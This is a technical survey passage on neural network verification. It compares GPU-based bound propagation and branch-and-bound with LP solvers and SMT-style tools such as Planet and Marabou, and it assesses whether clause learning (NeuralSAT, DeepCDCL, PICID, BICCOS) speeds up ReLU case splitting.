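Xu and colleagues ran their tests on one core of an Intel i7-7700K processor and one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPU. The LP-based search used the Gurobi solver on the same processor core, without a GPU. The table shows average seconds per property, with a one-hour limit. The Base properties are grouped by how long the LP-based search took, with easy ones under 800 seconds and hard ones over 2,400.

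| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-based search (BaBSR) | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches, slopes not tuned | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Tuned slopes, no batches | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Tuned slopes and batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

The full method was 4.5 to 44 times faster than the LP-based search. Batching on the GPU gave no advantage while the bounds stayed loose. Tuning the slopes made the search 2 to 10 times faster even with one case at a time, and batching then added another factor of 2 to 9. All three variants of the new method used the GPU, so the table shows the separate effects of tuning and batching, but not how much of the speedup over the LP-based search came from the algorithm rather than the hardware.

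Xu and colleagues also ran the full method without a GPU, on one, two, four and eight CPU cores. On a single core it was still much faster than the LP-based search, so part of the gain comes from the algorithm alone. It was also competitive with a search that combined an LP solver with a graph neural network that ran on a GPU and chose the splits. Speed increased less than proportionally with the number of cores, and eight cores were still far slower than one core with the GPU, especially on the Wide and Deep networks.

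This is the closest thing to a clean ablation. It shows that both the algorithm and the hardware matter, but not how much each contributes, because Xu and colleagues plot the CPU times without listing them and designed the algorithm for a GPU. An algorithm designed for a CPU might spend more time on each case to search fewer cases.

Bunel and colleagues developed another GPU verifier at about the same time. It also avoids LP solvers, but tightens its bounds by Lagrangian decomposition, which splits the relaxed problem into smaller parts and uses multipliers to make them agree. With the same splitting rule and GPU, it averaged 16 seconds on the easy Base properties and 230 on Deep, which was 33 and 12 times faster than the LP-based search. *Fast and Complete* was nearly three times faster than the decomposition method on Deep, but no faster on the hard Base properties. The two methods differed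 far less in speed from each other than from the LP-based search. This suggests that the largest speedup came from replacing the LP solver with simple gradient-based bounds that a GPU can compute in bulk.

Brix and colleagues likewise credit GPUs with making bound propagation and approximate LP solving more efficient in the competition. But the competing tools differ in too many ways for their rankings to isolate the effect of the hardware.

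### Memory, precision and start-up time

The coefficients take up a lot of memory. The second convolutional layer of the Base network has 1,024 ReLUs, and the network's input has 3,072 values. Bounding each ReLU's input from above and below therefore takes about 6.3 million coefficients, or 25 MB in 32-bit numbers. For a batch of 400 cases, they take 10 GB, nearly all the memory of a GTX 1080 Ti. β-CROWN largely avoids this by computing most hidden-layer bounds once and reusing them in every case.

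Most of these coefficients are 0, because a neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image. Standard deep-learning routines store the zeros anyway. Müller and colleagues report that GPU verifiers built on such routines ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly computes which earlier neurons can affect a given neuron and packs only their coefficients into a smaller dense matrix, which a GPU can still process efficiently. It proved robustness for a 34-layer residual network of about a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. But GPUPoly is incomplete, and that time covers bound propagation without any search.

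Wide layers are also slow to bound, because the work of pure backward substitution grows with the cube of the layer width. auto_LiRPA offers a faster variant that bounds the hidden layers by interval arithmetic and substitutes backward only from the outputs. Its running time is about that of one ordinary pass through the network times the number of outputs, but its bounds are looser. A GPU speeds up both methods without changing how their work grows with the size of the network.

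The number of outputs matters most when the bounds are part of training. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that a seven-layer convolutional network used 4.4 GB of GPU memory in normal training and 20.5 GB when each class had a separate bound. They reduced this to 10.3 GB by bounding the training loss directly, which is a single number. With separate bounds, a larger network, DenseNet, did not fit on four GTX 1080 Ti cards.

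Using 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers doubles the memory per case, so developers often accept the larger rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic. GPUPoly accounts for these errors by performing every operation in interval arithmetic, but this prevents it from using existing matrix libraries. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix et al., 2022) describes another GPU verifier, MN-BaB, that uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers depending on the benchmark. It runs bound propagation on the GPU but handles multi-neuron relaxations and mixed-integer programs on the CPU.

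A GPU can be a disadvantage on small problems. The organizers of the 2022 competition note that loading TensorFlow and acquiring a GPU can take about 5 seconds, while the easiest queries take well under one second. They subtract this overhead from the measured times because in practice a user would start the tool once and run many queries. Even after start-up, a small network uses little of the GPU's capacity. Multiplying two of the 50-by-50 matrices in an ACAS Xu network takes only 125,000 multiplications, so a verifier has to batch many cases to use thousands of cores, and at the start of a search it has only one case. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 competitor, Agate, that uses the GPU for all but very small models and reduces the batch size for large ones.

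### Linear programming on GPUs

Verifiers replaced LP solvers partly because those solvers ran on CPUs, but researchers have since developed LP algorithms for GPUs. The best known is PDLP, a first-order method, which means that it uses only gradients and never factorizes a matrix. It keeps a value for each variable and a multiplier for each constraint. *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) describes the core of the method, which alternates between two steps:

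1. Move the variables a short distance in the direction that improves the objective, taking the current multipliers into account, and clamp each variable to its limits.
2. Raise the multipliers of violated constraints, lower those of constraints with room to spare, and reset any multiplier below 0 to 0 if its constraint is an inequality.

Both steps mainly multiply a sparse matrix by a vector, the operation for which Lu and Yang found the most consistent GPU speedup. The original PDLP used a sequential procedure to decide when to restart, which the later cuPDLP replaced with one suited to GPUs. Nvidia's cuOpt software includes a GPU version of PDLP. Even so, *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes the best LP solvers as still mostly CPU-based.

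PDLP and β-CROWN both adjust multipliers by gradient steps. As a general LP solver, PDLP treats the network as one large sparse matrix, while β-CROWN propagates bounds layer by layer and can reuse the weights of a convolution. A verifier also doesn't need to solve the LP exactly, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) shows that this remains true when the LP includes constraints on several neurons together. A general GPU solver is therefore worth using only if it produces better multipliers in the same time.

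No verifier in the 2026 competition appears to use a GPU solver for linear programs. In the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the developers name Gurobi, GLPK and HiGHS as their LP solvers, and none mentions PDLP or linear programming on a GPU. One new tool, n2v, solves linear programs in batches with HiGHS.

Outside verification, *B³-PWL* (2026) applies branch and bound to optimization problems with piecewise linear functions, such as the ReLU, using a GPU solver that handles many linear programs at once. It credits α,β-CROWN with pioneering branch and bound on GPUs, and notes that exact LP-based solvers for general mixed-integer problems still make limited use of GPUs.

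## Bound tightening inside SMT-style solvers

Logical solvers adopted numerical bounds early. Planet, published in the same year as Reluplex, used the triangle relaxation to guide a SAT solver. Marabou began as a new version of Reluplex but has since replaced the original procedure and now runs DeepPoly-style bound propagation throughout its search.

### One round of Planet's search

For an example of how Planet's SAT and LP solvers work together, add a third ReLU with input z3 = x1 + x2 − 0.5 to the two-ReLU network and let it feed a second output. The query asks for y ≥ 1.5, where y is still r1 + r2. One round could go as follows:

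1. The SAT solver makes the first ReLU inactive, so r1 = 0.
2. Planet propagates bounds through the network. Since y is at least 1.5, r2 must be at least 1.5 too, so the second ReLU is active.
3. The LP solver finds that the relaxation still allows these choices, so the SAT solver makes another and sets the third ReLU to active.
4. The LP is now infeasible, because x1 + x2 cannot be at most 0 and at least 0.5.
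5. Planet adds a clause that forbids this combination: the first ReLU is active or the third is inactive.
6. The first ReLU is inactive, so the clause forces the third to be inactive. Every ReLU now has a fixed case, which makes the LP exact, and it has solutions such as (1, −1), where y = 2. The verdict is sat.

Ehlers compares step 2 to unit propagation, the rule by which a SAT solver sets the last unassigned literal of a clause to true when all the others are false. Step 2 takes time linear in the size of the network, far less than an LP call.

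The clause in step 5 omits the second ReLU, although the SAT solver's assignment included it. Planet finds the choices responsible for a conflict by *elastic filtering*. It gives each chosen constraint a slack variable that allows a violation, then minimizes the total slack. Here the minimum is 0.5, and only the first and third ReLUs need any slack. Planet fixes the largest slack at 0 and solves again, repeating until the LP becomes infeasible. The ReLUs whose slack it has fixed at 0 form the clause. Adding the second ReLU to the clause would halve the number of activation patterns it forbids.

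Planet also uses feasible LPs. It minimizes the sum of the outputs of the undecided ReLUs, which often puts many of them exactly on the ReLU's graph. It records which of these are active and which are inactive, and skips the LP call if the SAT solver later makes the same choices, because the relaxation is already known to allow them. If the minimum is above 0, at least one undecided ReLU must be active, and Planet adds a clause that requires this.

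Before the search, Planet adds the negated property as a constraint and tightens every neuron's bounds. In the two-ReLU example, this leads to the same deduction as Clip-and-Verify for the query y ≥ 2.5 and proves it unsatisfiable before the SAT solver makes any choice.

Ehlers also tested how much the relaxation helps other solvers, using 500 queries about the vehicle-collision network. Without the relaxation's constraints, both the SMT solver Yices and the optimizer Gurobi were too slow for practical use. With them, Gurobi was a little faster than Planet in most cases, while Yices was still slower. On this network, adding the constraints made more difference than the choice between a logical solver and an optimizer. Yices was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it computes with exact fractions.

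On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, Planet took 107 seconds to prove that changes of up to 8% to each pixel away from the border could not turn a particular 3 into a 4. At 12%, it timed out after four hours. Ehlers reports that the clauses it learned in that run were long, and long clauses rule out few patterns.

### Marabou in 2019

The first version of Marabou kept Reluplex's loop of simplex steps, repairs and splits, but its developers rewrote the program from scratch. They replaced GLPK with their own simplex engine because passing queries to GLPK and reading back the results had slowed Reluplex down.

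Marabou also added reasoning about the network as a whole. Reluplex derived bounds from individual equations and ReLUs without using the network's layer structure. Marabou stored that structure and bounded each hidden neuron by linear expressions in the inputs, as ReluVal does. Each round of bounding started from the search's latest bounds, and Marabou passed any tighter bounds back to the simplex engine. The logical part of the solver still controlled when to split and which case to undo, but the bounds reduced the number of ReLUs it had to handle.

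In its divide-and-conquer mode, Marabou tries to solve a query within a short time limit and, if it can't, splits the input region into parts. Each part becomes a separate query with a longer time limit. This can save time even on one processor, because bounds are tighter over a smaller region.

On 180 ACAS Xu queries with four cores, Marabou generally beat Planet but not ReluVal, and its developers concluded that it needed more network-level reasoning. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster than ReluVal on average.

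Split-and-conquer is a later version of divide-and-conquer. According to *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), it is modeled on *cube-and-conquer*, which divides a hard SAT problem by fixing some of its variables and gives each part to a separate solver. Marabou can divide a query by its inputs or by its ReLUs. By default, it divides by inputs only if there are ten or fewer, according to Wu, Isac and colleagues in *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

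### Minimizing the sum of infeasibilities

The repairs in Reluplex can go round in circles, as in the earlier trace. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, replaced them with a search that never leaves the triangle relaxation. They define the error of a ReLU with input z and output r as

E = min(r − z, r).

Inside the triangle, neither term is negative, and E is 0 exactly when r = max(0, z). The *sum of infeasibilities* adds up the errors of all ReLUs. A point in the relaxation where this sum is 0 is a real counterexample. If the sum's minimum over the relaxation is above 0, no counterexample exists.

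The sum is not convex, so an LP solver cannot minimize it directly. But if an activation pattern fixes which of the two terms to use for each ReLU, the sum becomes a linear cost. In the two-ReLU example with the query y ≥ 2.5, the costs are:

| Pattern | Cost | Smallest value in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| both active | y − 2·x1 | 0.5 |
| first active, second inactive | y − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| first inactive, second active | y − x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
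| both inactive | y | 2.5 |

No pattern reaches 0, so the query is unsatisfiable. The minimum of 0.5 is the shortfall that Reluplex kept moving around. For the query y ≥ 1.5, the first cost can reach 0, for example at (1, 0).

Solving an LP for every pattern would again require an exponential search, so Wu, Zeljić and colleagues sample patterns at random with a procedure called DeepSoI. It changes the case of one randomly chosen ReLU and solves the LP with the new cost. It always accepts the change if the cost doesn't rise, and accepts it with probability e^(−10Δ) if the cost rises by Δ. A rise of 0.1 is therefore accepted 37% of the time, and a rise of 2 almost never. Accepting some rises helps the search escape patterns that are better than all their neighbours but not the best overall.

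In the main experiments, DeepSoI stops after two rejected changes, and Marabou then splits on a ReLU. Marabou chooses the ReLU whose changes have recently affected the cost most, except near the top of the search tree, where it has too little data and follows a fixed order. The logical layer still guarantees completeness by covering both cases of every split, while the numerical cost determines where to look for a counterexample and usually which ReLU to split.

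Wu, Zeljić and colleagues tested this on 990 queries about 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. Each query ran on one processor thread with a one-hour limit. Every Marabou configuration started with the same DeepPoly bounds and used Gurobi as its LP or mixed-integer solver.

| Method | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Marabou, LP search without the sum of infeasibilities | 463 |
| Marabou's bounds, then a mixed-integer solver | 673 |
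| Marabou with DeepSoI, same splitting rule as the LP search | 711 |
| Marabou with DeepSoI, splits chosen by effect on the cost | 730 |
| ERAN with DeepPoly bounds and Gurobi | 663 |
| ERAN with multi-neuron bounds and Gurobi | 645 |

DeepSoI solved 248 more queries than the LP search with the same initial bounds and splitting rule. On a network with 2,048 ReLUs that steers a taxiing aircraft, it solved 70 of 90 queries, compared with 2 for the LP search. The mixed-integer solver also did far better than the plain LP search, so neither DeepPoly bounds nor exhaustive case splitting was enough to make Marabou competitive. ERAN, which relies on abstract interpretation, solved fewer queries with the tighter multi-neuron bounds than with DeepPoly, presumably because the tighter bounds took longer to compute.

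Most of Marabou's advantage over ERAN came from sat queries. With two threads each, both tools solved most of the unsat queries quickly, but Marabou solved many more of the sat ones. ERAN with DeepPoly bounds solved more queries than Marabou at time limits below about 30 seconds. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues left out α,β-CROWN and other GPU verifiers because Marabou ran only on CPUs, so the experiment does not show how DeepSoI compares with them.

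DeepSoI can also improve on adversarial attacks. In 120 tests on MNIST networks, AutoAttack, a strong attack program, first searched for the smallest harmful change to each image. Marabou, using DeepSoI, then found a smaller change in 53.3% of the tests, and those changes were 26.3% smaller on average.

### The native simplex engine and Gurobi

DeepSoI works with either Marabou's simplex engine or Gurobi. Wu, Isac and colleagues note that an external solver can be more efficient but requires a commercial licence. Another advantage of Marabou's own engine is that it can keep the bounds it derives while solving one LP and use them in the next.

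An experiment with the native engine suggests that these bounds matter. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues ran 360 queries with a fixed splitting order and varied the number of rejected changes before a split.

| Rejections before a split | Sat queries solved | Unsat queries solved | Average cases per unsat query | Average time per unsat query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 91 | 12,948 | 97.75 s |
| 3 | 196 | 90 | 6,122 | 83.6 s |
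| 4 | 204 | 89 | 5,586 | 108.1 s |
| 6 | 207 | 89 | 8,948 | 187.8 s |

The averages cover only the unsat queries that every setting solved. These queries have no counterexamples, yet searching longer for one more than halved the number of cases. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues attribute this to the bounds that simplex derived during the search, and infer that DeepPoly misses some of them. The extra LPs take time, so the setting with the fewest cases was not the fastest.

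### Marabou 2.0

Marabou 2.0 replaces Reluplex with DeepSoI as the default procedure for each case of the search. Whenever the search enters a new case, a component called the network-level reasoner runs DeepPoly with the latest bounds and passes the results back to the search, but Planet builds its triangles only once. The reasoner also offers six other analyses, including LP-based and mixed-integer bound tightening. If a user supplies only a list of constraints, Marabou tries to reconstruct the network's layers from them.

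Marabou 2.0 can also split a ReLU into its two cases by changing only variable bounds. Earlier versions could add new equations at a split, which forced the simplex engine to recompute its tableau. For each ReLU with input z and output r, Marabou 2.0 can define an extra variable a = r − z at the start, with a ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0. The active case then only needs the upper bound a ≤ 0, and the inactive case r ≤ 0. Wu, Isac and colleagues report that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. It also saves memory, because the search no longer copies the tableau at every split.

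In a comparison on 745 queries, with one core, a one-hour limit and no external solver, Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 MB. For one robot controller, the early version timed out on all five queries about whether the robot could get stuck in a loop, while Marabou 2.0 proved each one unsat in 6 to 14 minutes. A few sat queries became slower. Since the two versions differ in many ways, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better bounds.

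Marabou also has an optional mode that computes bounds and then gives the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program, instead of using Marabou's own search. Wu, Isac and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's search tend to solve different queries. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that Marabou used a similar approach on the competition's vision Transformer benchmark, where Gurobi reported some queries as infeasible although counterexamples were expected.

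### Dependencies between ReLUs

Some optimization-based verifiers in turn use techniques borrowed from logic. Venus, which Botoeva and colleagues published in 2020, finds dependencies between ReLUs and uses them to prune a mixed-integer solver's search. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues class Venus as a branch-and-bound method.

The clause that Planet learned in the three-ReLU example expresses such a dependency: if the third ReLU is active, the first must be active too. A mixed-integer program can state the same fact as an inequality. Let a1 and a3 be the 0–1 variables that are 1 when the first and third ReLUs are active. "First active or third inactive" then becomes a1 + (1 − a3) ≥ 1, or simply

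a3 ≤ a1.

The inequality and the clause allow the same activation patterns, but the clause has no effect until the SAT solver decides one of the two ReLUs. The inequality also constrains the LP relaxation, where both variables can be fractions. If a1 is 0.4, for example, a3 can be at most 0.4, which may tighten the bound before any split.

α,β-CROWN also learns from its search through the cuts of BICCOS, which need no external mixed-integer solver, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

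### How far the two families have converged

| | Planet | Marabou 2.0 | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | learned clauses and combinations known to be feasible | the bounds and ReLU cases of the current branch, and a simplex tableau | many open cases, with bounds, slopes and multipliers, and cuts |
| Deduces | fixed ReLUs from interval bounds, conflicts from an LP | bounds from DeepPoly and simplex, conflicts from an LP | bounds from propagation with tuned slopes and multipliers |
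| Splits on | a ReLU that the SAT solver picks | the ReLU with the most effect on the sum of infeasibilities, or inputs when it divides work | a ReLU chosen for its effect on the bound, or inputs |

The two families have largely converged on how they bound and split. Marabou and α,β-CROWN both propagate linear bounds through the layers, represent a split as a change in bounds, and use a numerical estimate to choose which ReLU to split. In 2024, α,β-CROWN was already learning cuts from its closed cases, while Marabou's developers were still adding full conflict-driven clause learning, even though it is a standard part of SMT solvers. NeuralSAT combines clause learning with bound propagation, so it doesn't clearly belong to either family.

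Marabou still organizes its search differently from verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which keep many open cases in memory and bound them in batches. Marabou works on one branch at a time and restores earlier bounds when it backtracks, using data structures modelled on those of the SMT solver CVC4. To work in parallel, it starts several copies of its engine.

Within each case, Marabou solves LPs to find a point in the relaxation, which DeepSoI then tries to turn into a counterexample. But α,β-CROWN mostly needs only a bound tight enough to close the case, so it can skip the LP solver. Wu, Isac and colleagues acknowledged a considerable performance gap between Marabou and GPU-based verifiers, especially on larger networks, and planned to add GPU support to Marabou's network-level reasoner.

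## Whether learning from conflicts speeds up ReLU case splitting

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) records why a set of choices failed, so the solver avoids repeating that combination. SAT solvers owe much of their speed on large formulas to it. Reluplex had only a simple form of conflict analysis, which may be one reason logical solvers fell behind on neural networks. Since 2023, several verifiers have combined full clause learning with newer bounding methods. Their developers all report gains, but only one experiment comes close to measuring the effect of learning on its own.

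### How CDCL works

A CDCL solver makes one choice at a time and deduces what follows from it. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with four clauses, which can be written with the variables P to T:

- Q or not P
- S or not Q
- R or T or not P
- not R or not S

Suppose the solver made T false in its third choice and has just made P true in its sixth. It continues as follows:

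1. **Unit propagation.** P forces Q, Q forces S, and P together with "not T" forces R.
2. **Conflict.** R and S are now both true, which violates the last clause.
3. **Explanation.** The solver traces R and S back to the choices that forced them. S depends on P, and R depends on P and "not T".
4. **Learned clause.** The solver adds "T or not P", which forbids this combination.
5. **Backjump.** The fourth and fifth choices played no part in the conflict, so the solver undoes everything after the third. T is still false, and the new clause immediately makes P false.

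The solver also restarts from time to time. It undoes all its choices but keeps the learned clauses, then chooses in a different order.

In a ReLU verifier, the variables are the states of the ReLUs and the clauses contain none of the network's arithmetic, so unit propagation can't infer anything at first. The theory solver finds most of the conflicts, and the verifier then has to work out which choices caused them.

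### Why learned clauses may prune nothing

A bound on the output sums contributions from many neurons, and every split on the path may have lowered it a little. Suppose that 20 splits lower the bound by 0.1 each and that the case closes with 0.05 to spare. Removing any one split would leave the case open, so the clause must include all 20 ReLUs, and it forbids only one of their 2^20 activation patterns. If the case closed with 0.55 to spare, the verifier could drop any five splits, and the clause would forbid 32 patterns.

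Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that a clause listing every split on the path to a closed case is useless in the rest of the same search tree. Every other case in the tree differs from the closed one in at least one of those splits, so it already satisfies the clause. The clause can only help in a tree with a different order of splits, for example after a restart.

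The two-ReLU example shows how a shorter clause helps. Suppose the verifier first makes the first ReLU active and then the second inactive. The bound on y is 2, so the case closes, and the obvious clause is "the first ReLU is inactive or the second is active". But the case closes even if only the second ReLU is fixed as inactive. With the first ReLU still unstable, CROWN's bound is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is also at most 2. The clause therefore shrinks to "the second ReLU is active", and the verifier can fix that ReLU as active at the top of the tree.

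On this network, the shorter clause saves no work. The verifier still has to close one case for each state of the first ReLU, for a total of three cases, the same as without learning. It has also computed an extra bound to shorten the clause. In a larger network, the clause would remove the inactive case of that ReLU from every open branch.

Finding short clauses takes time. A simple method is to drop one split at a time and check whether the case still closes, which requires computing 30 more bounds for a case at depth 30. This method may miss the shortest clause, and finding that one could require testing exponentially many subsets of the splits. A verifier that bounds cases as quickly as β-CROWN may do better to spend that time closing other cases.

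### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, the verifier that Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer developed, runs a CDCL search over the ReLUs and uses linear bound propagation in its theory solver. For each set of choices, it performs these steps:

1. Check with an LP solver whether the constraints are feasible, and tighten the input ranges.
2. Propagate linear bounds through the network, and close the case if they prove the property.
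3. Fix every ReLU that the new bounds show to be stable.
4. If the case is still open, choose the next ReLU with filtered smart branching, the rule that β-CROWN also uses.

After a conflict, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backjumps. It restarts once it has processed 300 cases or run for 50 seconds.

Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2022 and on a harder one of their own. For the harder benchmark, they generated 42 CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures and removed every problem that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 of the 60 remaining problems, all of them unsat, within 30 minutes each. Without restarts, it solved 20 fewer. Restarts also reduced the median number of choices by 9%.

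Both versions learned clauses, so this experiment measures the effect of restarts rather than learning. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without learned clauses would only amount to rerunning the verifier with a different random seed, which they expect to help little, but they did not test this. A new order of splits can help on its own because it may avoid a bad early choice, and SAT researchers found random restarts useful even in solvers without clause learning.

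They also cite the length of the learned clauses as evidence that learning helps. On a network with 62,464 neurons, the average clause had 16 literals and so ruled out 2^62,448 activation patterns. But ordinary branch and bound rules out just as many when it closes a case after 16 splits. Clause length would support learning only if the clauses were much shorter than the paths they came from, and Duong and colleagues do not report path lengths.

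Comparisons with other tools do not isolate the effect of learning either. NeuralSAT verified far larger networks than Marabou, which had no clause learning, but it also used different bounds and, on large benchmarks, a GPU. α,β-CROWN, which did not use CDCL, solved all 60 of the hard problems, and MN-BaB solved 47. However, α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned it for the competition's benchmarks over several years, while NeuralSAT was an untuned prototype.

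The same group extended NeuralSAT in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The new version, VeriStable, makes three changes:

- It uses linear programming to tighten the bounds of individual neurons and find more stable ReLUs in each case. In one small example, this raises the lower limit of a neuron's input from −0.16 to 0, so that neuron needs no split.
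- It processes many open cases in parallel instead of backtracking between them.
- It adopts restart rules from SAT solvers.

Duong, Xu and colleagues report that VeriStable solves 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT and that each change helps. Since NeuralSAT already learned clauses, the gain comes from bounding, parallelism and restarts. They note that any verifier that splits on ReLUs could use these methods.

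### DeepCDCL

*DEEPCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds clause learning to Marabou. It uses Z3 for the SAT part and shortens clauses by elastic filtering, the LP-based method from Planet. Elastic filtering often took a long time, so it runs outside the main search. Ten threads search for a solution while ten others analyse failed paths and add the resulting clauses to a shared pool. The analysis threads process only the latest path and skip any case that the LP solver cannot refute even with all its splits.

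Both DeepCDCL and Marabou ran with 20 threads. On 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 30 minutes each, DeepCDCL solved 47 more unsat queries than Marabou and two more sat ones. It was over 100 times faster on 11 queries. On 470 MNIST queries, with a limit of one hour, DeepCDCL solved four more unsat queries but six fewer sat ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the sat results to search order. DeepCDCL stays in a part of the tree that has no counterexample until it has proved that part unsatisfiable, while Marabou's threads explore more widely.

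In a case study on a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, Marabou visited 179 cases and DeepCDCL visited 17. The conflicts that Liu and colleagues describe each involve one or two ReLUs, so short explanations exist in some trained networks. But they chose this query as an illustration, so it does not show how common such conflicts are.

DeepCDCL also simplifies Marabou's data structures and limits how often it splits the inputs. Liu and colleagues did not run it with learning turned off, so it is unknown how much of the speedup comes from the learned clauses.

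### Clauses from infeasibility proofs

When an LP solver finds a case infeasible, it can also give a weighted sum of the network's equations that contradicts the variables' bounds. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, use this sum to learn clauses without solving the case again. Their verifier, PICID, combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. It finds the bounds that the contradiction depends on and includes in the clause only the splits those bounds come from. Bounds that Marabou derived earlier have their own proofs, which PICID traces back in the same way. It removes unnecessary proof steps with a variant of the algorithm from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025).

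In the two-ReLU example with the query y ≥ 2.5, one proof for the case "first active, second inactive" is

y = r1 + r2 ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0 ≤ 2.

This uses both splits, so both enter the clause. Another proof is

y = r1 + r2 ≤ 2 + 0,

where r1 ≤ 2 follows from the input range. Only the second split is needed here, and the clause is again "the second ReLU is active". How short the clause becomes therefore depends partly on which proof the LP solver finds.

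Isac and colleagues compared PICID without parallel search to a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. The last column compares average times on the unsat queries that all configurations in the comparison solved.

| Benchmark | Queries | Unsat solved, Marabou | Unsat solved, PICID | Sat solved, Marabou | Sat solved, PICID | Speedup on unsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 | 95 | 40 | 42 | 2.3 |
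| Cersyve | 20 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 202 | 246 | 578 | 620 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 540 | 165 | 209 | 36 | 25 | 4.6 |

This comparison rules out parallelism as an explanation, and bounding differs little because PICID still uses Marabou as its theory solver. But PICID also chooses splits differently, mixing Marabou's rule with VSIDS, a SAT heuristic that favours variables from recent conflicts. VSIDS depends on conflict analysis, so some of its benefit comes from learning in a broad sense, but the experiment cannot separate that benefit from the effect of pruning by learned clauses. As with DeepCDCL, the results for sat queries are mixed. A learned clause only removes regions without counterexamples and does not guide the search towards a counterexample.

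PICID's results on ACAS Xu also suggest that bounding matters more than learning. NeuralSAT solved 135 of the unsat queries, while PICID solved 95, or 110 on 16 cores. Both solvers learn clauses and ran without a GPU. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's lead to incomplete bounding methods, which PICID omits because they are hard to prove correct in detail.

### Learned cutting planes

Zhou and colleagues use closed cases differently in BICCOS, a part of α,β-CROWN. They turn each conflict into a linear inequality, like a3 ≤ a1 in the Venus example, and add it to the relaxation of every open case. If a closed case has p active and some inactive splits, and a_j is again the 0–1 variable for ReLU j, the cut is

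(sum of a_j over the active splits) − (sum of a_j over the inactive splits) ≤ p − 1.

Only the activation pattern of the closed case violates the cut. In the two-ReLU example, the case "first active, second inactive" gives the cut a1 − a2 ≤ 0. Before any split, this cut does not improve the bound of 3, because the relaxation still reaches 3 with a1 = a2 = 0.75. The shorter conflict "second inactive" gives a2 ≥ 1, which fixes the second ReLU as active. The same argument for the first ReLU gives a1 ≥ 1. With both of these cuts, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

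To shorten a cut, BICCOS scores each split by how much it improved the bound. It keeps all splits whose multipliers are above 0 and, among the others, drops those with the lowest scores. Then it bounds the case again using only the remaining splits, and if the case still closes, those splits form the new cut. In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues tried this once per closed case, and only in the first 40 rounds of branch and bound. For hard queries, this took 3 to 20 seconds in total. BICCOS also processes the shallowest cases first, since they have the fewest splits and give the shortest cuts.

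Zhou and colleagues had to extend GCP-CROWN to use these cuts, because a split may already have fixed some of the variables in a cut. With their extension, all open cases can share one set of cuts.

The experiments with BICCOS give the clearest evidence on whether learning helps. Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN and a basic version of BICCOS on the same hardware with the same splitting rule. The basic version adds only learned cuts and a step that shortens them. The table gives the share of queries each method proved, the upper limit on that share, and the average number of branches for queries that needed branch and bound.

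| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | With learned cuts | Upper limit | Branches, β-CROWN | Branches, learned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 3,145 | 3,331 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 63,810 | 18,614 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 52.0% | 65.0% | 18,106 | 9,804 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 1,566 | 26,609 |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 59.5% | 62.5% | 84.0% | 1,886 | 1,465 |
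| TinyImageNet (2024) | 67.5% | 70.0% | 78.5% | 907 | 903 |

Learned cuts increased the share of queries solved in all ten tests, by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points. These gains are small. Out of 200 queries, BICCOS solved six more on CIFAR-100 and five more on TinyImageNet. The effect on branch counts is less clear. On CNN-A-Mix-4, BICCOS averaged 17 times as many branches as β-CROWN, perhaps partly because it also solved harder queries that β-CROWN could not.

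Cuts from a general mixed-integer solver sometimes did better than learned cuts. On the OVAL benchmark, the solver's cuts raised the share of proven queries from 66.7% to 83.3%, while learned cuts raised it to only 73.3%. But on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, the solver could not finish its first LP within 200 seconds. Learned cuts therefore help most on networks that are too large for such a solver.

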